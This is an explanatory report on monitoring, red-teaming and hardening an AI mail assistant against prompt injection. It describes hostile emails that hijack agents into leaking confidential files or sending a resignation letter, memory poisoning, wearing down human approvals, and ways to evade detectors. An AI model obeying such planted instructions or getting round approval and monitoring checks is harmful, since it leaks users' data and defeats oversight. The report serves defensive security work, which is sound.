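Microsoft advises linking records for as long as the agent's memory lasts. If the identifier changed with every session, it would not connect a false note planted in the agent's memory in March with the theft it causes in April.

*AgentTracer* (2026) describes a system that traces a hijacked agent's actions back to the text that caused them. If that text is a stored note, the system can be extended to search older logs for the tool call that wrote it. In an exploratory test on 45 attacks that spanned multiple sessions, the system found the entry point more than 85 percent of the time, but the paper's formal evaluation excludes this result. The search only works if the company logs memory changes.

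A log of tool names and message lengths is cheaper and less intrusive, but it reveals much less. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on recorded sessions and compared their AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random attacked session a higher score than a random normal one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Detectors that used only the tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments reached about 0.64. Detectors given the text of the arguments and responses exceeded 0.89.

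Default settings may not capture that text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for recording what agents do, includes a conversation identifier when one is available but makes message contents optional. A company that accepts the defaults may therefore collect roughly the kind of records on which Zavrak's detectors did badly.

Recording everything is risky. A full log would contain private mail, customers' details and, after a search, a copy of the price calculation, so a thief could steal them from the log without attacking the assistant. Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* advises companies to balance what investigators need against privacy and legal limits on retention, and to encrypt the records and restrict who can read them. Zhang and colleagues also list tampering with telemetry as a route of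 attack, so the assistant should not be able to edit its own log.

Storage is usually the smaller problem. If the company's 400 employees each start five sessions a day, at 200 kilobytes per session, the log grows by 0.4 gigabytes a day, or about 146 gigabytes a year. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* describes keeping recent records ready to search and moving older ones to cheaper storage. Recording doesn't have to slow the assistant noticeably either. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which concerns malfunctions rather than attacks, collecting the measurements took a median of 674 microseconds per step.

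The company might keep full text for 30 days, and only sources, tool names, recipients, memory changes and file fingerprints for a year. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. It lets an analyst confirm that a particular file left the company's systems without the company keeping another copy of it. Memory changes should be among the last records the company deletes.

### Matching text or watching behaviour

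The quickest rule to write looks for phrases from known attacks. It is cheap to run and can look extremely good in a test.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) shows why such results can mislead. It uses recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking and office work while reading text that contains planted instructions. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6 percent of the runs where the attack succeeded and in none of the normal runs. A rule that matched those phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. But the phrases also appeared in 94.7 percent of the runs where the attack failed, so a match showed that someone had attempted an attack but not whether the agent had obeyed.

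*DriftNet* (2026) makes the same distinction between attempted and successful injections, and adds that legitimate content can look suspicious. Knowing about attempts to manipulate its assistant is useful to the company, but a count in a weekly summary would be enough for those, while the analyst on call needs an alert when the assistant follows an injected instruction.

Text detectors can also learn accidental patterns in the test data. On AgentDrift, a benchmark of artificial sessions, a detector trained on the full text reached 0.999. Its strongest indicator of a normal session was the word "2026", which appeared in 74 percent of the normal training sessions and fewer than 5 percent of the attacked ones. Real fraudsters have no reason to avoid writing the year. When Abbasi and colleagues ran the same detector on AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.520 and it flagged nothing at its original threshold.

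Rules about behaviour apply to what the assistant does, however the mail is worded. The fraudster can keep rewording the mail, but the file still has to reach an address whose mail he can read. Unless he has broken into a customer's mailbox, that address will probably be new to the company.

Behavioural clues can mislead too, especially when a program selects them. Several of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, which an attacker can change. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut one detector's detection rate from 77 percent to 3 percent, and another's from 68 percent to zero. The researchers didn't check whether the longer attacks would still have fooled an agent. Before relying on any clue, though, a blue team should ask whether the attacker controls it and how hard it would be to change.

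These detectors also become less reliable when the system changes. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools a detector had learned, the share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from 19 to 66 percent. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports that a monitor adjusted for one model performed at chance on another and raised alarms on 75 percent of healthy runs, but reached an AUROC of 0.885 once the researchers readjusted it. The company should therefore measure its false alarms again whenever it adds a plug-in or the supplier replaces the model.

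### Judging the whole session

Some attacks consist entirely of steps that could happen on any working day, so no single step is worth an alert. For example, the fraudster mentions in one email that the bids team has a new archive address, and in another he asks for a list of current bids. Later, the assistant files a document in the "archive".

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) draws on a year of red-team attacks on deployed agents. Attacks that built up gradually over a session were highly effective and hard to detect, because neither the first misleading input nor any later step clearly looked abnormal by itself. Detecting them required analysing behaviour across the full session, "something most systems did not have". Microsoft doesn't say how many systems it tested, so we can't put a percentage on "most", but the evidence is still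 valuable because it comes from deployed systems rather than a benchmark.

The red team also got past human approval very often. It wore people down with repeated requests, or split an action into steps that each seemed too small to question. Microsoft recommends watching how often and in what pattern an agent asks for approval. If the mail assistant normally asks an employee twice a day and then asks fifteen times in ten minutes, the blue team should look at the session even if the employee approved every request.

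A hand-written rule can cover part of a session by combining marks, as the rule for the outgoing mail does. A language model can also judge the session. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, gives a model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and has it check whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. In the version that Abbasi and colleagues tested, the model never saw the text that the agent's tools returned, so planted instructions could not reach it that way.

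This monitor performed much better on new data than the trained detectors did. On AgentDojo, it flagged 90 percent of the hijacked runs and 17 percent of the normal ones with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and 88 percent and 4 percent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. These results may overstate its performance, because Meta had already evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo. On AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31 percent of the harmless sessions.

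Timing matters as much as accuracy. Zavrak's detectors need the complete session, and Abbasi and colleagues also treat detection as an audit of finished sessions, so the price calculation has already been stolen by the time an alert appears. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) distinguishes this kind of audit from reviewing a message or tool call just before it takes effect. A late alert can still be useful, because the bid isn't due until next month and a company that knows about the theft can change its price.

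### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the assistant's supplier monitors all its customers together and sees 200,000 sessions a day. In four of them, an attacker has taken control of the assistant. The supplier tries the rule from the third row of the table, which flags file searches that the employee didn't ask for. The rule flags 90 percent of attacks (its recall) and 0.1 percent of normal sessions (its false-alarm rate).

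On average, this rule raises 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 true alerts and 0.001 × 199,996 ≈ 200 false alerts a day. About 1.8 percent of its alerts (3.6 of 203.6) are therefore true.

The supplier then tries the combined rule, which requires outside content followed by mail to a new address. Its recall is lower, at 75 percent, because it misses attacks that don't send mail to a new address. But harmless sessions rarely meet both conditions, so the false-alarm rate drops to 0.005 percent.

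| Per day | Unrequested search | Outside content, then mail to a new address |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 3.6 | 3 |
| Missed attacks | 0.4 | 1 |
| False alerts | 200 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.8% | 23% |
| Analysts' time, at 10 minutes per alert | 34 hours | 2.2 hours |

The first rule finds more attacks only if analysts read all its alerts. If they have time for 30 alerts a day and pick them at random, they will find about 0.5 attacks a day, compared with 3 under the combined rule.

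Better recall would hardly help the first rule. If it caught all four attacks, 2 percent of its alerts would be real instead of 1.8 percent. For half of its alerts to be real at the present recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0018 percent. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting network break-ins, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

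It also urges defenders to study false alerts as closely as true ones. For example, most of the supplier's ten false alerts might come from sales staff writing to new prospects. Exempting sales staff would be a mistake, since they handle the bid prices. Alerting only when a message includes an attachment from a confidential folder might remove the same false alerts with less risk.

The company would have fewer alerts to review than its supplier. With 2,000 sessions a day and the same rates, it would see two false alerts a day from the first rule and one attack about every 25 days. The share of real alerts is just as low, but one person can easily review two alerts a day, so the company might reasonably keep the rule that misses fewer attacks.

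Published detectors have much higher false-alarm rates than these invented ones. *AgentSentry* (2026) reports that its defence allowed no successful attacks on AgentDojo, with false positives on 2.06 to 5.15 percent of harmless runs. At 200,000 sessions a day, that would be roughly 4,100 to 10,300 false positives. AgentSentry tries to clean the suspicious text and let the agent carry on, so a false positive is less of a burden than an alert that a person has to read, but nobody could staff a monitoring desk to read that many alerts a day.

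Test sets tend to hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven detector evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2 percent of sessions were attacks, which is still a thousand times the supplier's rate.

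The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless sessions are used for testing. The same detector flagged 12 percent of ordinary sessions and 39 percent of harmless sessions made to resemble attacks. If 2 percent of all sessions were attacks, 4 to 12 percent of its alerts would be real, depending on the mix of harmless sessions.

The supplier could use a cheap rule first and have a language model judge only the sessions the rule flags. If the model performed as well as the Claude version of AlignmentCheck did on AgentDojo, the search rule's 204 daily alerts would shrink to about 11, of which 3 would be real. If it performed as that version did on AgentDrift, about 66 alerts would remain, again with 3 real ones. The second estimate may be more accurate, because the model would see only sessions that already looked suspicious.

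These studies all tested detectors on benchmarks rather than on a company's live sessions. Live tests are harder because nobody has a complete list of which sessions were attacks. A company can still measure its own false alarms, and that may be the more useful number.

### Replaying and varying the attack

Red and blue teams usually test detection rules together, which is called purple teaming. In the process Orchilles describes, the red team carries out the attack and both teams look for steps that raised no alert. They check which records each step produced and note any gaps. The blue team then starts with a broad search, checks how often the same activity occurs normally, and narrows the search until it produces few false alarms. Finally, the teams test the alert, ways to evade it, and the response to it. If no alert appeared, the red team's activity log helps them work out whether a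 record was missing, the rule was faulty, or the alert went to the wrong person.

A single replay proves little because, as Microsoft (2026) points out, the same prompt can lead an agent to use three different sequences of tools today and a fourth after an update. The assistant might search for the price calculation in one run and open it from a list of recent files in the next, so a rule that detects only searches would miss the second run.

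The teams then have to vary the attack on purpose. Suppose they collect 20 sessions of each kind in which the assistant obeyed the testers:

| Version of the attack | Caught by a rule on attack text | Caught by the combined behaviour rule |
|---|---|---|
| The red team's original mail | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| The same instructions in other words | 3 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| The same instructions in another language | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
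| The original mail, but the file leaves through a web link | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

A team that stopped after the first row would install a text rule that detects only its own red team's mail, and believe it had solved the problem. This mistake is easy to make because the tester's mail is the blue team's only example, and the wording is its most obvious feature. The last row shows a different gap, which is that the behaviour rule covers only one way out of the company. The teams could add a rule for shared links, or at least record that nobody is monitoring them.

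The variations should cover whatever the attacker can easily change: the wording, the place where the instructions are hidden, the order of the steps, the recipient, and the time between planting a note and using it. Someone who didn't write the rule should choose some of the variations.

A rule's recall is the share of successful attacks that it flags. If the testers send 100 hostile emails, the assistant obeys 20 and the rule flags 15 of those 20, recall is 75 percent, not 15 percent. With only 20 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 91 percent. *AgentShield* (2026), which describes a system that sets traps for hijacked agents, also separates the attack success rate from the system's detection rate.

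AgentShield's test for false alarms used 485 harmless runs, made by running 97 tasks five times each. Even if none had raised an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.6 percent, which would mean more than 1,200 false alerts a day for the supplier. To support a claim of 0.005 percent, a rule would have to raise no alarms in about 60,000 independent normal sessions. The supplier has that many in a morning, so it can run a new rule for a week without sending anyone the alerts, have analysts check a sample, and count how many were false.

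The teams should also measure the time from the attacker's step to somebody acting on the alert. Suppose records take 5 minutes to reach the central log, the rule runs every 15 minutes, and an analyst opens the alert 20 minutes after it appears. The delay could be 40 minutes. Running the rule every minute would cut that to 26, but using a better model to judge sessions would not shorten it.

A rule that works today can fail silently after an update. *Defender for AI services* (Swift, 2025) describes a set of safe simulated attacks that trigger Microsoft's alerts on demand, and compares it to the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs are meant to detect. The mail assistant's company could send itself a hostile email every week, with a fake file as the target, and check that the alert arrives. Microsoft also suggests tracking the share of attack scenarios for which a company has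 the necessary telemetry. That is a sensible way to find gaps, but having the telemetry doesn't mean that any rule would detect the attack in it.

In a joint exercise, the analysts know that an attack is coming, so some weeks later the red team should replay a variant without telling them and see whether anyone suspends the assistant.

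## Turning a scenario into hardening

Suspending the assistant stops the theft in progress but leaves the attack path open to the next fraudster. To harden a step on that path, the company can remove or restrict the capability the attacker needs, require a person's approval, filter what the assistant reads, or use a model its supplier has trained to resist such attacks.

### Five kinds of control

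| Control | In the mail assistant | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the capability | The assistant can write mail to outsiders but can't send it | Employees have to send every such mail themselves |
| Restrict the capability | Once the assistant has read outside mail, it can't open confidential folders until the employee starts a new session | An employee answering a customer has to look up the price |
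| Require approval | An employee confirms any mail that takes company files to an outsider | Interruptions, which people may stop reading |
| Filter the input | A program keeps suspicious mail away from the assistant | Some genuine mail is missing from the morning's summary |
| Train the model | The supplier trains the model to ignore instructions in the mail it reads | The model may ignore a customer's delivery instructions that the employee wanted it to use |

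Removing a capability protects a system best, but it is hard to propose late in a project. Microsoft finds that the most expensive safety failures almost always come from a design decision that nobody questioned, such as giving an agent a tool. By the time a red team finds the problem, the developers have built most of the system.

The company could still remove the ability for some people. Suppose only 30 of its 400 employees let the assistant send mail to outsiders. Removing the ability for the other 370 would bother almost nobody, and a hostile mail to a random employee would then have only a 7.5 percent chance of reaching an assistant that can mail the file out. This helps much less if the 30 are the sales staff, because the fraudster would probably write to them anyway.

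One restriction is the "logged out mode" that Fortune (2025) describes in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent. In this mode the agent works without the user's account credentials, so an attacker who hijacks it can reach less, but the agent can't do anything that needs a login. A mail assistant with no access to mail would be useless, so the company has to restrict something else. The rule in the table uses the marks for outside text that the blue team added for monitoring. An even simpler restriction, which involves no AI, is to move the company's price calculations out of the shared folder and give only the bids team access.

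Different scenarios need different controls. For example, giving the assistant read-only access to drafts would stop the attack on the draft bid, but requiring approval for outgoing mail would not. With read-only access, though, the assistant could no longer help write bids.

### Limits on actions and filters on text

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives an example of why filters struggle. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that used an email about a company restructuring. The email listed plausible office tasks and claimed the reader's assistant had permission to send an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process.

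According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text as hostile or harmless usually miss developed attacks like this one. To catch them, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the facts needed to expose it.

Filters can also flag harmless text while failing to stop attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. When they set it to flag 1 percent of harmless text, their best attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. At the mail assistant's company, a filter with that setting would flag about 80 of the 8,000 outside mails each day and barely slow down a fraudster who writes ordinary English.

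Limiting what an agent can do works without having to identify malicious text. OpenAI separates the *source*, through which an attacker influences the agent, from the *sink*, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so the payment system caps the refunds. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

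Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that designers make a stricter assumption, that a model that reads untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information it has been given. For the mail assistant, this means asking what the fraudster could do if he controlled the model's output. If the software requires an employee's approval to release the file, he can't get it just by persuading the model.

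A filter that stops 95 percent of hostile mail still lets one in twenty messages through, and the fraudster can reword the ones it blocks. A limit on outgoing mail works however the hostile message is worded, but other ways out, such as the shared web link, need their own limits. Some can be surprising, as in a user's demonstration described by Fortune, where a button on a web page made the Atlas agent overwrite the user's clipboard with a malicious link that the user could paste later.

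A rule that trusts every address the company has written to before also has a gap, because the fraudster could ask an innocent question, wait for a reply and then send the hostile mail. The company can close this gap by keeping a list of approved recipients for confidential files instead of trying to block misleading sentences, which nobody can list completely.

Some attacks never reach a sink. A hostile email might make the assistant falsely tell an employee that the customer has extended the bid deadline by a week. The company could lose the contract even though the assistant only read mail and wrote a summary, which it must be able to do. Here the company depends on the filter, the model's training and an employee who checks the original message. Limits on actions should be funded first to prevent theft, but they can't replace the other controls.

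### Designing an approval request

Approval lets the assistant keep its abilities and leaves the final decision to a person, but attackers can get past it. Microsoft's red team exploited this failure more consistently than any other in its year of attacks on agents. Testers wore people down with approval requests and also exploited systems in which the agent did not reliably ask for approval. In several operations, they used a piece of outside content to cause a serious result, such as stolen data, without anyone doing more than starting the agent.

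Microsoft's 2026 recommendations address these weaknesses by having ordinary program code trigger the request every time, so that it never depends on the model. For the mail assistant, the code that sends mail would stop and wait whenever a confidential file is about to leave the company.

The same code should write the request from the actual tool call. If a hijacked assistant writes it, the employee might see "Send the requested document to the archive." A request built from the tool call would read "Send bid-prices.xlsx, from the confidential bids folder, to an address this company has never written to." The fraudster can influence the assistant's description, but the real recipient has to appear in the call. The request should show the original folder as well as the file name, in case the assistant has copied the file and renamed it "meeting notes".

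A single request can also hide several actions. "Tidy up the bids folder" might mean copying a file, renaming it and sharing it with an outsider. Microsoft recommends splitting such a request into its parts before anyone approves it, and asking for stronger approval when an action is hard to reverse or could do widespread damage. The company might set these levels:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Approval |
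|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | Yes | None |
| Move an internal meeting | Yes, with some inconvenience | None, but the employee gets a notice |
| Send a routine document to a known customer | No, but it would do little harm | The employee |
| Send anything from the bids folder to an outsider | No, and it could cost a contract | The employee and a member of the bids team |

Levels like these reduce the number of requests. Suppose the assistant sends 1,200 emails to outsiders each day and 60 of them contain company documents. Asking about all 1,200 would interrupt each employee three times a day on average, while asking about only the 60 would interrupt them about once every seven working days. Employees are more likely to read a request if requests are rare. The rule must also cover text copied from a document into the body of an email, or the fraudster will ask for the prices without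 the attachment.

The company shouldn't count on keeping its rules secret. In many of the red team's most damaging attacks, testers first got the agent to reveal details of its own design, often just by asking. These details can include what triggers an approval request, so the approval rule has to work against a fraudster who knows it.

### Checking plug-ins and other agents

Approval comes near the end of the path, but Microsoft also recommends controls at the start, where the assistant takes in plug-ins and messages from other agents. It counts 336 malicious plug-ins found in the marketplace for OpenClaw, the agent system that MITRE investigated.

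A plug-in for an AI agent can be dangerous without containing any harmful program code. The agent reads a description of each tool in ordinary language, and an attacker can hide instructions there. Microsoft therefore advises companies to treat these descriptions as code and to:

- keep an inventory of every plug-in, tool description, prompt template and outside tool server that each agent uses;
- verify a plug-in's signature and provenance (who made it and how it reached the company) before installing it;
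- scan descriptions for hidden instructions;
- fix the version in use, which engineers call pinning, and watch for changes.

Signing and pinning cover different parts of the tampered plug-in path. A signature exposes a copy altered after the maker signed it, but not one that an attacker altered inside the maker's firm beforehand. Pinning helps in that case because the new version doesn't install itself, so the company has time to review it or hear about the break-in. However, pinning also delays useful security fixes until they are reviewed. Neither measure covers text that an unchanged plug-in fetches from elsewhere, such as a meeting title written by an outsider, so the assistant should treat that text as untrusted.

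Companies that run several agents also need to verify each agent's identity. Suppose a purchasing agent asks the mail assistant for the price calculation and claims to act for the finance director. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a cryptographic credential when the company sets it up, attaching a verifiable identity to every message in high-risk systems, and refusing extra permissions to an agent that merely claims a role. These measures would stop an impostor, but not a real purchasing agent that has read a hostile invoice, because its credential would still be valid. The agent's permissions must therefore be narrow too. Microsoft warns that such checks are difficult to add after deployment.

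### The Gemini defence programme

A company that buys its AI assistant has to rely on the supplier to train it. The most detailed public account of such training comes from Google DeepMind, where Shi and colleagues tested and trained the Gemini models.

Their main test closely resembles the mail assistant's problem. A user who has already mentioned private information, such as a passport number, asks the model to summarise the latest mail, which contains hidden instructions. The attack succeeds only if the model calls the mail-sending function with the attacker's address and the correct number. A second version uses calendar events. The attacker doesn't know the private information, so the same hostile text has to work across many invented conversations.

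Shi and colleagues used three automated attack methods. Two of them, TAP and Actor Critic, write hostile text in natural language. The third, Beam Search, adds strings of random-looking characters. In every setting, at least one method succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against an undefended Gemini 2.0. Producing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

The researchers then added eight defences to the model, one at a time, and used each attack method to optimise its text against each defence. In 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence, the adapted attack did at least as well as one prepared without the defence. In the other eight it did worse, but the researchers suspect that the defence had only interfered with the optimisation, since the older attacks still worked.

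For Gemini 2.5, Google trained the model itself to resist attacks. The team first created varied conversations with many tools and kinds of private data, and generated thousands of successful attacks on them. They then warned the model about the danger, collected its responses, and kept only those in which it ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. They trained the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good behaviour.

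On 1,799 test prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92 percent to 18 percent. The results were less impressive when the attack methods could adapt to the new model:

| Scenario and attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mail, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Mail, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Mail, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
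| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Defences can look strong on a fixed set of attacks but fail once attackers adapt to them. The average fall in the table is about 47 percentage points, which is a real improvement, but most of it comes from Beam Search. Persuasive language remained much harder to resist, especially in the calendar scenario, whose function the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

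Adding a warning not to reveal private information cut TAP's success in the calendar scenario from 94.6 to 6.2 percent. The warning accounted for most of that drop, since it had already held TAP to 10.8 percent on the older, untrained model. The warning is also broad, so a mail assistant given the same one might refuse to send a customer her own invoice. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning works well because their test is simple, with the attacker needing only one extra function call, and that it might do worse against longer attacks.

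Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss in the model's other abilities, which counts against the common belief that this kind of training always makes a model less useful. But training and testing used the same three attack methods, so the results don't measure how well the model resists an untried method. The tests also left out the safeguards Google puts around Gemini in its products. They conclude that training is necessary but insufficient, and recommend combining it with designs such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted part of the system.

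### Browser agents and newer results

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an adaptive attacking model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to help defend its Atlas browser agent. The attacker sends hostile text to a simulator, which shows how the agent would respond, including its reasoning. The attacker then revises the text and tries again several times before its final attempt. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so this access should help OpenAI find attacks before they do.

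In one attack, the automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-team campaign or in outside reports. OpenAI used the successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards and to train a new version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas users.

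The account contains no success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer the agent became. OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. Fortune (2025) reports that Brave, a rival browser company, has warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to such attacks.

Anthropic tested its browser agent with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0 percent of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6 percent with the original safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. The improvements included better classifiers, which scan all untrusted content the model reads, and a better response when they detect a possible attack. These results are evidence that a good filter can help considerably, at least against techniques its makers know. Anthropic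 says human researchers still consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, and it regards even a 1 percent success rate as a meaningful risk.

Repeated attempts remained a serious problem. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, a hundred would have succeeded about 99 percent of the time. Some of the targets must therefore have been much harder to break than others.

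By July 2026 the figures were better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a 2.0 percent success rate for prompt injection against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9 percent for Luna, another version of GPT-5.6. A supplier could therefore double its customers' exposure by switching from Sol to Luna, with no change that an employee would notice.

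The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic scanned the input and blocked dangerous actions before they took effect. Without these two layers, the attack success rate was 3.7 percent. These are Anthropic's own tests, and even if the 129 scenarios were independent trials, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent. The result still supports pairing filters with limits on actions. According to Schneier on Security, preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, though developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks.

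### Turning a finding into a regression test

A later change can undo whatever controls the company chooses. Someone might add a plug-in, the supplier might replace the model, or an engineer might rewrite the code that sends mail. Regression tests are meant to catch this. Microsoft released RAMPART, its tool for writing such tests, partly because lessons from red-team exercises tend to stay in reports that engineers working on other products never see.

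Engineers write RAMPART tests in pytest, a common tool for testing programs in the Python language. An example in Microsoft's *RAMPART Documentation* asks an agent to summarise the third-quarter reports after the test has planted hostile content. The test fails if the agent calls its mail-sending tool. The company could turn the fraudster's attack into a test in the same way:

1. The test creates a synthetic employee with a fake price calculation and puts the hostile mail in the employee's inbox.
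2. It asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.
3. It records every tool call and checks whether the fake file has gone to an outside address.
4. If the file has gone out, the test fails, and the company can hold back the change that it was about to install.

RAMPART supplies the attack routine, the checks and the report. The company has to write the code that connects RAMPART to its assistant and choose what counts as a failure. Microsoft's *Overview* distinguishes attacks, which check for bad behaviour, from probes, which check for good behaviour. The company needs both, because an assistant that refuses to open any mail would pass every attack test. A probe could check that the assistant still summarises a customer's order correctly, which would reveal a filter or warning that interferes too much with the assistant's work.

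RAMPART can repeat each test because an attack may fail twice and work the third time, as the tool's lead, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, told IT Brew. Engineers choose the number of runs and the share that must be safe. In an example from Microsoft's announcement, an action must be safe in at least 80 percent of runs. An assistant could meet that threshold even if an attack worked one time in five, and a fraudster who made ten independent attempts against it would have an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

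The 80 percent figure is only an example. Microsoft's *pytest Integration* gives a default threshold of 100 percent. The same page states that any unsafe run fails the whole group, which is inconsistent with a lower threshold. A team should check how its version behaves before relying on either rule. A threshold of 80 percent may be reasonable for testing how well the assistant writes summaries, but a test for theft of a bid price should fail if there is a single leak. Even with that rule, ten runs would usually miss an attack that works 3 percent of the time.

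The company can test some controls without this uncertainty. Approval depends on ordinary code, so engineers can skip the model, call the mail-sending function directly with a confidential file and check that the approval request appears, as it should every time. One test would then measure how often the assistant obeys the fraudster, and another would check whether the approval step works when it does. With only the first test, a broken approval step could go unnoticed for months if the model behaved well.

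Each finding should also produce more than one test. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* quotes Siva Kumar on how Microsoft's incident team used RAMPART to generate 100 variants of a reported flaw, measure how well each worked, apply fixes and retest every variant. He says this took hours instead of weeks. CyberScoop's *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents* reports that he compared those hours with a week of manual work. Both estimates come from the tool's maker, but automating a hundred repetitions would plausibly save a lot of time.

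RAMPART can run the tests whenever engineers change the code. The mail assistant's company should also run them on a schedule, because the supplier may replace the model even if the company changes nothing.

### Who owns the fix

Microsoft sensibly leaves fixes to its product teams, because the people who run a product know what a change would break. With RAMPART, the teams' engineers also write and run the tests, and they treat failures like any other bug.

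When a company buys its assistant from a supplier, fixing a single finding may involve several parties. The supplier controls the model and perhaps the approval screen, the IT department controls permissions, and the head of bids decides who can open the price folder. If the red team sends all of them one report titled "Assistant leaks confidential files", each can reasonably assume that another will act. A better report names one person responsible for the whole finding, and an owner and deadline for each change. Until the supplier delivers its part, the company can make the changes within its own control, such as moving the folder.

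Unowned findings leave signs that an outsider can look for:

- The same attack path appears in two successive red-team reports.
- The record says "supplier informed", with no reply and no date for asking again.
- The company has accepted the risk, but nobody's name is on the decision and it never expires.
- Someone has switched off the failing test or lowered its threshold until it passed.
- The fix blocks the red team's exact wording and nothing else, often because the person who received the finding could change only the filter.

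In one case that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the red team exploited an outdated component to attack a video-processing AI service. The developers updated the component and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. The update fixed the known flaw, and the isolation limits what an attacker could do with any other flaw in the component.

Fixes can create new risks, which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair. For example, if the company stops its assistant from opening price files, a salesperson in a hurry might paste one into a public chatbot. Before anyone closes the finding, someone who didn't make the fix should repeat the attack, try a few variants and ask the assistant's users what they now do instead.

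## Whether scenarios anticipate real attacks and reduce harm

After a year of this work, the company with the mail assistant will want to know whether it was worth the money. That depends on whether attackers do what the red team imagined and whether preparing for it prevents any harm. The red team might predict the fraudster's mail exactly, but the fraudster might still get the price calculation because nobody fixed the permissions. Or a fraudster might never write, but moving the file out of the shared folder might stop a departing employee from copying it.

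### Microsoft's predictions after a year

In April 2025, Bryan, Severi and colleagues on Microsoft's red team published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, which listed 27 ways an AI agent could fail, 16 of them concerning security. Microsoft describes that version as largely forward-looking. In June 2026, when the team could draw on twelve months of attacks on deployed agents, it published a revision that reported how the predictions had fared.

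Several predictions held up well. Bryan and colleagues had called indirect prompt injection potentially the most significant failure for agents, partly because it leads to other failures. A year later, it was still the red team's most reliable way to get into the systems it tested. Their case study of memory poisoning used an ordinary-looking email to attack an email assistant that could write to its own memory. In the later tests, the red team often combined injection and memory poisoning in this way. The 2025 list also included bypassing human approval, which the team later exploited more consistently than any other failure.

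All three predictions came from the part of the list covering failures already known from other AI systems. The 2025 list also had six security failures that the team considered unique to agents, such as one agent impersonating another, but none of these is among the main patterns Microsoft reports from its tests. This may be because few of the deployed systems had several agents working together, but Microsoft doesn't report how many did.

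The revision added seven categories:

| Added in 2026 | What happens | Relation to the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | An attacker hides instructions in a plug-in, prompt template or tool description | Microsoft treats it as new |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal | Separated from agent compromise |
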